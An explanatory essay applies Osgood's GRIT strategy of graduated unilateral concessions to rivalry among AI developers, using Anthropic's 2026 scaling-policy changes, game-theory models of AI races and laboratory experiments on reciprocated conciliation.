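# Graduated unilateral initiatives and AI rivalry: from Osgood's GRIT to the company steps of 2026

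## Agreements that wait for every party, and Osgood's alternative

Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, is a strategy for rivals who distrust each other too much to negotiate. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed it in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on its own, and invites the other side to respond with a step of its own. If the other side does, the next step is larger. Each such step is a unilateral initiative, meaning a concession or disclosure that a party makes without a prior agreement and without making it conditional on a response. Reciprocation is a comparable step by the rival, whether or not it is of the same kind.

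Osgood wanted a way out of a deadlock in which each of several rivals would accept a limit if all the others did, but would rather have no limit than be the only one to keep it. Each waits for the rest, and nothing begins, although everyone might prefer the limited world to the present one. An arrangement to adopt such a limit has a mutual-adoption requirement, meaning that it takes effect, or is worth joining, only if all the relevant rivals adopt it. Sometimes the requirement is written into a legal text. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 stayed out of force for decades because it needed ratification by 44 named states and several of them held back. More often the requirement exists only in the parties' own calculations. In 2026 one of the leading AI companies twice put that calculation in writing.

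### Anthropic's pledge and what replaced it

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer, meaning that it trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that set out the protections needed at each level of dangerous capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

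Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that pledge. Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

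People disagree about how firm the old promise was. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed to "escape clauses" in earlier writing about such policies. Another replied that a promise to delay would be strange if it lapsed whenever other groups were not delaying. Anthropic itself described the previous policy as binding regardless of what other developers did.

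The new version separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix then lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour changes what Anthropic will do:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
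- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and will delay until it does.
- If a single competitor adopts a markedly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to catch up, without necessarily delaying anything.

The promise to match all competitors depends entirely on mutual adoption, so one careless rival near the frontier is enough to suspend it. Even if every developer copied the promise word for word, it would not prompt any of them to act first, since each could keep waiting for evidence about the rest. The promise to copy a single competitor's better protection is closer to Osgood's approach, because a rival that goes first with an inexpensive and visible measure has some reason to expect Anthropic to follow. Anthropic's *Responsible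 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, still included the appendix on competitors.

Between those two versions, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then speed up the next round. It appeared on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed for verifying that developers around the world had really slowed, and if other developers at or near the frontier also slowed in a verifiable manner. This offer is narrower than the appeal to rivals suggested by the headline of Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. "Expect" is weaker than "promise", and the sentence, read strictly, leaves open what Anthropic would do if the conditions failed,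 including whether it would slow alone.

The rest of Anthropic's argument, though, makes a solitary slowdown look unlikely. Anthropic wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less", because it would change which laboratory leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A coordinated pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules for what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. Anthropic acknowledged that arms-control treaties had solved comparable problems, but only over decades. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* accordingly treats the proposal as an extremely complex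 form of arms control.

Anthropic compares a full pause by everyone with a full pause by one company, and it does not count any response from rivals as a benefit of the lone pause. This leaves out the kind of step Osgood proposed, which was much smaller than a pause and which he judged mainly by what the other side did next. Anthropic had once hoped for something similar. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the February change, the company recalled that it had seen capability thresholds as moments when it would put safeguards on its own models first, and then use the evidence to press other companies and governments to act.

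### Why Osgood expected an answer

Osgood thought that much of the arms race came from how each side interpreted the other's actions. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (The Harvard Crimson, 1961) reports that he told Tocsin, a Harvard disarmament group, that every Cold War move induced both a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image". For example, one government adds missiles because it is afraid. Its rival sees the missiles but not the fear, takes them as proof of aggressive intent, and adds missiles too. Because the first government regards its own weapons as plainly defensive, it can find no innocent reason for the rival's response and becomes more afraid. Both governments now see each other as aggressive, and their own buildups have helped produce the evidence for that view.

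Osgood said disarmament negotiations seemed futile in that atmosphere. A government that already believes the worst of its rival can dismiss any friendly proposal as propaganda or a way to gain time. He insisted that governments would misunderstand each other's statements until actions made the meaning clear.

But the process also showed that the two powers were watching each other closely and responding quickly, which gave Osgood hope. His example was modest. Early in 1961 the Soviet Union returned the surviving crew of an American RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft, and President Kennedy repeated that U-2 spy flights were over. By Osgood's account, the "editorial images" of both countries changed markedly. Although this is evidence about the tone of newspapers rather than military policy, it suggested to him that the two powers could also respond in kind to conciliatory steps. In his book he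 called the result "an arms race in reverse".

The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz's 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives* opens with a related argument by the political scientist Mulford Sibley. Sibley observed that the arms race had grown out of a long series of unilateral steps, not negotiation, so he asked whether unilateral steps towards peace could work as well as those towards war had.

A friendly act changes a hostile image only if the hostile explanation for it becomes hard to believe. A costly signal is an act that a party with hostile intentions would lose too much by imitating, so it gives evidence of the actor's intentions. Osgood wanted GRIT's opening steps to carry little risk, but a cheat could also take steps that risk almost nothing. To compensate, he relied on many steps, in several fields, kept up for longer than a trick would be worth.

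Horowitz was sympathetic to the strategy but doubted its psychology. He argued that advocates assumed the two superpowers were growing alike and could be brought to see reason, when the Cold War rested on national interests that had hardened over years and on officials who behave irrationally under stress. Initiatives might even spread fear at home, for instance among factory workers whose livelihood came from military production. His objection matters because a first step can correct a misunderstanding between sides that both prefer mutual restraint, but it gives an advantage to a side that wants to win and has understood its rival perfectly well. Anthropic's account of the AI race mentions both distrust and the reward for continuing while others stop, and Osgood's psychology addresses only the distrust.

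### The rules

Osgood drew up conditions that a friendly gesture had to meet. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon, reprinted six of them from his book in an article on independent peace initiatives.

No initiative may destroy the initiator's ability to retaliate, and Osgood's other conditions depend on this one. He was writing for a country with a large nuclear arsenal, and he wanted it to keep enough of that arsenal to answer an attack with unacceptable damage, along with the conventional forces to meet smaller aggression. A state that keeps these forces can misjudge its rival now and then and still be safe. Sarah Bidgood, an arms-control specialist, notes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) that Osgood's list had grown to ten criteria by 1980, with much greater emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

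The risk also has to start small. If the rival exploits the opening step, the initiator should be able to absorb and repair the loss. At Harvard, Osgood suggested making the American early-warning system work in both directions, so that the Soviet Union could see that no first strike was coming. He also mentioned withdrawing from some foreign bases. The Crimson described the initiatives under discussion as peripheral to disarmament proper, and they were meant to be.

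The initiator must announce each step publicly before carrying it out, and identify it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Without the announcement, a rival may miss the step or attribute it to budget cuts or weakness. The declared policy connects the separate acts, so people who see the third may recall the first two. But Osgood added that, until the announcement, the opponent should not be able to predict the field, place or time of the next step. He seems to have wanted the initiator to keep control of the sequence. A rival that knew what was coming could discount it in advance or start demanding it.

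When announcing the step, the initiator explicitly invites the rival to reciprocate "in some form". This lets the rival choose how to respond, since it may have nothing of the same kind to give or may not want to be seen copying. The initiator may not demand reciprocation. Horowitz made this a test of good faith, counting an initiative as genuine only if no demand for reciprocal action precedes or follows it. A demand would turn the step back into a bargaining offer, and the parties would return to waiting for each other.

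The initiator carries out each step it has announced, on the schedule it gave, whether or not the rival has promised anything. In Osgood's view of words and deeds, withholding an announced concession because the rival had not replied would confirm that the announcement was propaganda. He also explicitly required sincerity, warning that both allies and enemies would soon notice its absence. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) still lists perceived sincerity among the factors such measures are likely to depend on.

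Osgood also asked the initiator to continue for a considerable time, regardless of whether the other side reciprocated immediately or events elsewhere raised tension. This is his most demanding condition and his vaguest. A suspicious government will probably treat the first step as a trick and wait, so one unanswered gesture is little evidence about whether the method works. But Osgood did not specify how long "considerable" is, and the initiator carries the burden of its step in the meantime. Whether that burden is worth carrying depends on the size of the step, the gain from a response and the odds of getting one.

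Osgood wanted initiatives spread over different places and over cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal matters as well as disarmament. This variety makes the waiting easier, because a state that makes all its concessions in one field will eventually be weak there. Steps in many fields are also harder to dismiss as a matter of local convenience.

Finally, Osgood said that initiatives should be "graduated in risk according to the degree of reciprocation". The initiator takes a bolder step after a good response and keeps the steps small if the rival stays silent. If the rival tries to exploit the situation, the initiator resists firmly enough to restore the earlier position and then returns to the policy. The international-relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler objects, as Bidgood reports, that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who proved trustworthy over small matters will prove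 so over large ones, and that the temptation to behave opportunistically rises with each round. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A record of small reciprocated steps is evidence about small steps, and at some point the parties will want inspection or a binding agreement to go further.

### Neighbouring strategies

Horowitz distinguished GRIT from unilateral disarmament, with which critics often confused it. Unilateral disarmament means rapidly dismantling an entire military, or at least its nuclear arsenal, whatever the opponent does, while GRIT keeps the deterrent and makes only marginal concessions. He distinguished both from unilateral arms limitation, in which a state sets its own ceilings, discloses a good deal about its forces, and says publicly what it will do if others take advantage. Anthropic's early scaling policy resembles unilateral arms limitation more than GRIT,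 because it was a standing limit on the company's own conduct, without a series of growing steps that each carried an invitation to reciprocate.

Tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory, is closer to GRIT. A player using it cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players who start fresh will cooperate indefinitely, but if they are already in conflict, each keeps copying the other's hostility. GRIT is meant for players already in conflict. Unlike tit-for-tat, it has a player respond to a hostile move with a friendly one, explain it, and repeat it for a while even if the other side doesn't reciprocate.

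In treaty negotiation the parties exchange promises before anyone acts, and they usually insist on terms that look equal. Osgood put action before promises and did not require the steps to match. He wrote that GRIT was "more like courtship than marriage", with the players leading and following by turns. He did not oppose treaties. Initiatives sought the same ends and might supply the momentum that talks lacked. Bidgood sees the looseness as an advantage because it could make arms control possible among more than two parties and among parties with unlike forces. The drawback is that no party is bound, so each can take back what it has given.

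The sociologist Amitai Etzioni arrived at a similar doctrine at about the same time and called it gradualism. He proposed starting with limited, largely symbolic gestures that required nothing in return, because they were meant to establish communication and some trust before either side risked anything important. Arms reductions would follow. *'Gradualist' Stresses Synchronized Peace*, in The Harvard Crimson, records a talk at Harvard in which he proposed reducing conventional arms first and nuclear arms second, because conventional weapons were the ones used in armed subversion. He saw arms control as a step towards abolishing the weapons. Etzioni put more weight than Osgood on an initial stage in which neither side gives up anything of military value, and he later interpreted the events of 1963 as a test of the idea.

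### Restraint, transparency and conditional pledges

Initiatives differ in what the initiator gives up. A restraint step gives up or delays a capability, as when a state halts nuclear tests or a company postpones a training run. A transparency step lets others see more, as when a state admits inspectors or a company admits outside evaluators. Osgood's two-way warning system was a transparency step, and his withdrawal from bases was a restraint step. The two kinds of step carry different risks for the party that goes first. A company that delays a model may lose ground to rivals that do not, while one that publishes its safety findings loses mainly secrecy and perhaps some reputation.

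In its February policy, Anthropic withdrew its general commitment to restraint but promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, whatever its competitors did.

The June statement is a soft conditional pledge, a promise to act only if rivals act too, and belongs to neither class. Such a pledge requires nothing of its maker until the condition is met, so it reveals little about intentions. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and persistent critic of the industry, concluded in Outlook Business that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. He may be wrong about the motive, but the statement cannot rule it out. A conditional pledge may still help a rival that is thinking of going first, because it indicates what response the rival can hope for. But if every party has only made a conditional pledge, all of them are still waiting for another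 to act first.

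## When a first concession pays: the reasoning with numbers

Whether a side gains by conceding first depends on what its rival wants. Game theorists describe the two main possibilities with two simple games, in which two players choose once, at the same time, between restraint and racing. The games differ only in how a player ranks the four possible results. A higher number means a result the player likes better.

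| Result for the player | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 3 | 2 |
| It races while the rival shows restraint | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It shows restraint while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever the rival does. Racing earns 3 points instead of 2 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 2 each if both had held back.

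In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or the trust dilemma, a player does best by racing only if the other races. Joint restraint is stable because neither player gains by leaving it. Joint racing is also stable, because a player who stops alone cuts its payoff from 1 to 0. Two players who both prefer joint restraint can therefore keep racing for years because each expects the other to race.

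In the assurance game, a side races only because it expects the other to race, so a single first step can work. If the step convinces the rival that the initiator will hold back, the rival does best by holding back too, without any threat or payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival does better by racing even if it fully believes the initiator will hold back, so a convincing step only assures the rival that it can exploit the initiator safely.

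Repetition can change this. Suppose the players of a prisoner's dilemma meet repeatedly, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A player who races first gets 3 in that round and 1 in each round after it, while players who both keep holding back get 2 a round each. Holding back does at least as well as racing if the chance of another round is at least one half. But if both players know which round is the last, cooperation breaks down. Nobody can punish racing in the last round, so both will race in it. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *To regulate or not* (2019), a study of AI races, includes players who apply tit-for-tat to safety precautions, copying what their rival did in the previous round. But a rival who skips precautions may win the whole prize before copying can have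 any effect.

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that states are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or assurance game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Both could be right about different concessions, since a company might willingly run an expensive safety test if its rivals did, but still take a chance to pull ahead of them. In these terms, Horowitz thought that advocates of unilateral initiatives had assumed an assurance game without showing that they were in one.

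### One step, worked through

A party usually does not know what kind of rival it has. Suppose the initiator has the assurance payoffs in the table. A trustworthy rival has the same payoffs, while an exploiter has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Let p be the initiator's estimate of the probability that its rival is trustworthy and will answer restraint with restraint. Restraint is then worth 3p to the initiator, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is worth at least as much as racing only if p is at least one half.

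Now suppose that p is only 0.3. (The numbers here are invented to show the mechanism.) Restraint is worth 0.9 and racing is worth 1.3, so the initiator races. A trustworthy rival with the same doubts also races, and each gets 1.

The initiator can instead take a limited step and see whether the rival matches it. Suppose trustworthy rivals match such a step 90% of the time and exploiters 30% of the time. Out of 100 rivals, 27 of the 30 trustworthy ones match, and so do 21 of the 70 exploiters. That makes 48 matches, 27 of them from trustworthy rivals, so a match raises the initiator's trust from 0.3 to 27/48, or about 0.56.

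That is above one half, so restraint on the main matter now makes sense. It is worth 3 × 0.56, or about 1.69, compared with 1 for mutual racing, a gain of 0.69. The chance that the rival matches the first concession is 0.48, so the expected gain before the initiator moves is 0.48 × 0.69, or about 0.33. This assumes that the exchange also reassures a trustworthy rival, which had its own doubts about the initiator.

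The initiator has to weigh that gain against what the step could lose. Restraint against a racing rival gives 0 where racing would have given 1, so a step that risks a share s of the stakes can lose s. The simplest accounting subtracts all of s, even when the rival matches the step, and ignores any benefit from the matched step itself. Since the prospect is worth 0.33, a step is then worth taking if it risks less than about a third of the stakes. Risking a tenth is worthwhile, for example, but risking half is not. This accounting is strict, because two rivals who both hold back usually gain something at once, and including that gain would justify larger steps.

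The result depends on how much more often trustworthy rivals match a concession than exploiters do. If both match 90% of the time, the initiator's trust stays at 0.3 after a match, because a match gives it no information about which type of rival it faces. If trustworthy rivals match 90% of the time and exploiters match less often, a match raises trust, but trust stays below one half if exploiters match more than about 39% of the time.

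A rival's silence is also evidence. In the example, an unmatched step cuts trust from 0.3 to about 0.06, which would be a good reason to stop at once, despite Osgood's advice to persist. His advice is sound only to the extent that trustworthy rivals are slow to answer. If they match an opening step only 40% of the time and exploiters match it 10% of the time, silence lowers trust only to 0.22, and a second low-risk attempt may be worth making.

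### Steps that an exploiter can afford

The example's weakest assumption is that exploiters stay at 30% however small the step is. An exploiter gives up less by faking a match when the step is smaller and safer. If matching a step worth a tenth of the stakes will win the initiator's trust on the rest, an exploiter who sees this has a strong reason to fake the match.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out this reasoning in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), an article that cites both Osgood and Etzioni. He defined trust as a belief about the other side's preferences, as the example does. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation.

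*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model. Both players choose between restraint and racing, see what the other did, and then choose again. Neither knows the other's type, and the stakes in the first round are some multiple of those in the second. The payoffs in the table above fit this model, so we can calculate how large the first-round stakes should be when trust is 0.3.

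An exploiter that shows restraint in the first round gives up one point times the first-round stakes. In return, it may lure a trustworthy player into restraint in the second round, which raises the exploiter's score there from 1 to 3. It meets such a player three times in ten, so the deception gains it 0.6 points on average (0.3 × 2). The exploiter therefore fakes restraint if the first-round stakes are less than 0.6 times the second-round stakes, and races if they are higher.

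A trustworthy player also runs a risk in the first round. Per unit of stakes, it can expect 0.9 from restraint and 1.3 from racing, so restraint lowers its expected payoff by 0.4. Its average gain from mutual restraint in the second round is again 0.6, so it accepts first-round stakes of up to 1.5 times the later ones. When first-round stakes are between 0.6 and 1.5 times the later ones, trustworthy players hold back and exploiters race, so the other side can tell from the first move which type it faces.

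Below that range, exploiters imitate restraint part of the time, and trustworthy players, knowing this, reciprocate only part of the time. Above it, no one risks a first concession. If initial trust is high and the first-round stakes are low, everyone cooperates in the first round and the exploiters defect in the second.

Offensive realists, international-relations theorists who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that a usable range exists. They argue that any signal risky enough to be credible will be too dangerous for a frightened but well-meaning state to send. Kydd answered that trustworthy states and exploiters lose equally when exploited, but only exploiters gain from exploiting. Trustworthy states are therefore always somewhat readier to cooperate, and some range of stakes will separate the two types "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The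 range can be very narrow, though. At a trust of 0.1, the same calculation gives first-round stakes between 0.2 and 0.25 of the later ones. Deep distrust therefore calls for a smaller opening step, and an initiator who has to guess the other side's payoffs has almost no room for error. The proof also assumes that players draw the right conclusions from what they see, and Yoder and Haynes found much less cooperation in the laboratory than the model predicts.

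This is awkward for GRIT because, at a trust of 0.3, a step worth a tenth of the later stakes is far below the range that separates the types. A rival who answers a step also has an advantage over Kydd's players, since it already knows that the initiator has held back. If matching one step were enough to win the initiator's full restraint, a patient exploiter with these payoffs would match any step worth less than twice the later stakes.

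Osgood's rule of graduated risk is a partial remedy. If the initiator answers each matching concession with only a slightly larger one, an exploiter can gain little by defecting at any one stage. As long as the exploiter keeps matching, whatever its motives, the initiator gets the restraint it wanted. Wheeler's worry about rising temptation then applies mainly to the last stage, if the gain from defecting there is large enough to be worth waiting for.

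The initiator can also choose a step that a trustworthy party can take with little loss but an untrustworthy one would find hard to fake. A state that shifts its military spending towards defensive weapons loses little if it has no wish to expand and a good deal if it does, which is why Yoder and Haynes list such a shift among credible signals. Inspection works similarly because it mainly exposes those who have something to hide.

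### More than one rival

With several rivals, the initiator may need several matches at once. If it faces three, each with an independent 0.48 chance of matching, all three will match only about 11% of the time. Even if all three match, and trust in each is 0.56, the probability that all of them are trustworthy is just 0.18. Raising that probability to one half would require trust of about 0.79 in each rival. A second matched step from all three, at the same rates, would be just enough, provided that exploiters found it as hard to fake as the first.

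The effect of one rival's refusal depends on the kind of benefit that restraint brings. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything, a single rival who refuses can take what the others have given up. The initiator's payoff is then 0 even if two of its three rivals match its restraint, the same as if none did. If each party's restraint removes a similar part of the danger, however, the benefits add up. With the example's payoffs, restraint then does at least as well as racing when at least half of the rivals join in. If two of the three do, the initiator gets 2 points from restraint, against 1.67 from racing.

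Rivals' decisions are also not really independent. A second company may match because the first did, which helps the initiator. It may also match on the understanding that everyone will, and withdraw when someone doesn't. In that case, a single refusal adds one racer and also undoes the matches the initiator already had.

### RAND's model

Economists and other analysts have begun to build such reasoning into models of the AI race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives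 less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and both know all the payoffs.

The country that wins the race receives A and the other receives B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. A country that accelerates alone raises its expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of the assurance game.

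Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 1 and a coordination game if it is 4. For a country to stay at the baseline, the probability it assigns to its rival doing the same must be at least the gain divided by the shared cost. With a shared cost of 4, that is 2/4, or one half, as in the example with trustworthy rivals and exploiters. With a shared cost of 20, one in ten is enough, so a country that fears a common disaster can act with much less trust in its rival.

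In the coordination game, a first step could change behaviour by raising the rival's confidence above that threshold. This would be simpler than in Kydd's model, because countries that know each other's payoffs do not need to work out whether the other is secretly an exploiter. They only need to settle which of two stable outcomes to expect. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, a first step would achieve nothing unless it changed the payoffs.

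In the model, the whole of c applies as soon as one country accelerates, and a second country accelerating adds nothing to it. This weakens the case for lone restraint, because restraint by only one side never makes anyone safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results would change if the risk grew with the number of countries accelerating.

They also consider a repeated version, in which the countries invest round after round until AGI arrives and collect smaller returns in the meantime. Both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. In an example based on the prisoner's dilemma with a shared cost of 1, each country's return in each round before AGI is 1 if both stay at the baseline and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 1.5. Joint restraint then holds as long as AGI has less than an even chance of arriving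 in any given round. So a first step could start a lasting exchange even between rivals who would exploit each other in a single encounter. But AGI is the kind of final prize an exploiter might wait for, and the closer it seems, the less the threat of future punishment deters. The threat also works only if each country notices when the other accelerates.

### The Leuven model

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach more hopeful conclusions about states' self-interest. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses gives up speed for complete safety, though in the formulas it can still win. If a racing state wins,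 its system has a 15% chance of escaping control, a figure the preprint bases on surveys of AI researchers. Unlike in RAND's model, restraint by one side reduces the danger, because no catastrophe follows if the side that paused wins.

A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. Loss of control costs both states C, which may be larger than 1 because extinction would be worse than any victory is good. The other quantities are the size of the frontrunner's lead and the uncertainty about the technology, which makes a lead less decisive. Four outcomes result:

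- In *Preemption*, racing is the only stable outcome, because each state fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. A first step leaves the rival's best choice unchanged.
- In *Trust*, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. This is the assurance game, and a believable first step could move the states from the race to the pause.
- In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard uses the chance to overtake it. The frontrunner's restraint changes behaviour only if it also changes what the laggard thinks about the danger or the value of winning.
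- In *Safe Harmony*, the cost of catastrophe is so high that both states find it rational to pause.

The formulas in the preprint's appendix give the range of C for each outcome. When two states are equally capable, the winner gains everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), Preemption applies below a C of about 1.6, Trust from there to about 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. If W falls to 0.7, Trust runs from about 0.8 to about 5.9. An initiator that could credibly promise to share the benefits of winning might therefore make a pause rational for a rival that would otherwise race.

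A lead makes the frontrunner's first move more important. If W is 1 and the frontrunner is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale, Subversion covers values of C from about 1.4 to 3.6. When C is between about 3.6 and 16, the laggard would race if the frontrunner raced and pause if it paused. The frontrunner prefers to pause in either case, so it can move first without trusting the laggard, as long as the laggard can see that it has stopped.

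Which zone applies depends on what governments believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 onwards as signs that the perceived cost is rising. This evidence shows concern, but not that any government puts C above 1.6. A government that took extinction seriously would presumably put C far above 8.9 and, in this model, would pause alone. None of the leading AI powers has paused, so either they rate the danger much lower or the model omits something that drives their decisions.

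In their preprint, Roussel and colleagues treat two players as a reasonable simplification and expect additional players to shrink the zones in which a pause is rational. Abraham and colleagues leave games with more players to later work. Neither model includes the small step central to GRIT, because each allows only two actions. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third, in which a state puts more effort into safety while continuing development, but they expect it to be rational only under very specific circumstances.

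## Experiments and records of superpower behaviour

Kydd worked out how rational players would react to a first concession, while social psychologists have observed how people do react, mostly by having them play versions of the prisoner's dilemma for points. Subjects usually face a simulated opponent that follows a script, so everyone in a group meets the same behaviour and experimenters can trace differences between groups to the script.

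### Announcements and conditions

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, ran several such experiments on GRIT. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), 96 people, half of them women, played three blocks of trials with a simulated player. In the first block, which had ten trials, the simulated player cooperated half the time. In the second, it continued this way with the control group, but with the other group it announced a conciliatory strategy and carried it out, with some retaliation. In the third, it cooperated with both groups on every trial, so any difference between the groups in that block must come from what subjects had learned to expect.

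Lindskold also varied the order of moves, because a side that concedes first can be exploited. Some subjects chose after the simulated player, so they could see that it had cooperated and take advantage at no risk. Others chose before it and had to rely on its stated intention. The rest chose at the same time, as in the standard game.

A companion experiment from 1981 examined the same weakness by varying the wording of the announcement. After the tenth trial, some subjects received a handwritten note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will". Others received a note saying, in effect, that the other player would cooperate because that was how both could get the most points. A third group received no note. Subjects who received either note cooperated more than those who received none, and the unconditional note led to more cooperation than the conditional one. Its advantage was clearest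 in the third block, when the other player cooperated throughout and was easiest to exploit.

This supports two of Osgood's rules, that the initiator should announce its steps and that it should not make them depend on a response. The evidence for the second rule is less clear, because the unconditional note also explained that both players stood to gain points, while the conditional note gave no reason. Some of the difference may be due to that explanation. The conditional note still did better than saying nothing, which is mildly encouraging for conditional pledges of the kind Anthropic made in June 2026. But the player who sent it also went on to cooperate steadily, so the subjects could judge that player's actions as well as the pledge.

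Osgood also wanted the initiator to resist exploitation just firmly enough to restore the earlier position. *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) tested something close to this with 60 women. Each subject first threatened a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When she carried out the threat, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from her in return. It then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Women who had lost ten points, the same amount they had inflicted, cooperated more on the first block of promises than those who had lost five or twenty.

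### GRIT against tit-for-tat

*Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) compared GRIT with tit-for-tat, a much stronger competitor than an opponent that cooperates half the time. Forty men and forty women played a prisoner's dilemma that Betz described to them as an arms race. Each move offered six choices instead of two, which left room for partial concessions. The simulated opponent used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, and either communicated with the subject or stayed silent, which made four conditions.

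GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and it drew the most when combined with communication. Communication also made subjects less likely to deceive the GRIT player. Friendly acts thus seem to work better when the initiator explains them.

Subjects also exploited the GRIT player more often than the tit-for-tat player. The two findings are compatible, because repeated concessions give well-disposed opponents more to reciprocate and other opponents more to exploit. On this evidence, someone who wants to change a rival's behaviour would choose GRIT, but a government that could not survive being exploited once would care more about the risk of exploitation.

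Betz thought that GRIT might need modifying to reduce exploitation, and the obvious modification is to add some tit-for-tat. In a later experiment, 120 subjects played the same kind of six-choice game against either plain GRIT or GRIT combined with tit-for-tat, with varying amounts of communication. The combination had no advantage. The firmness already built into GRIT seems to have provided whatever benefit tit-for-tat could have added, although one experiment is not enough to settle that.

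The sociologist Martin Patchen reviewed the wider research in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (1987). Laboratory studies and studies of relations between states both showed that a general policy of reciprocity usually won an adversary's cooperation, if the side using it also took unilateral initiatives to escape periods when both sides were stuck competing. This gives initiatives a narrower role than Osgood did, since they serve only to break deadlocks and the rest of the strategy is ordinary reciprocity.

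### Real opponents

A scripted player makes every concession in the script and has no preferences for the subject to worry about. The experiments therefore show how people respond to an initiator that persists, but not whether a real initiator would persist. Yoder and Haynes used people on both sides to test Kydd's two-round model. Their 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates at Purdue University, were randomly paired over 18 sessions and played between 24 and 43 games per session.

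Players knew the chance that the other person was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second, in which a player could earn up to a dollar. Between the rounds, each player guessed the other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

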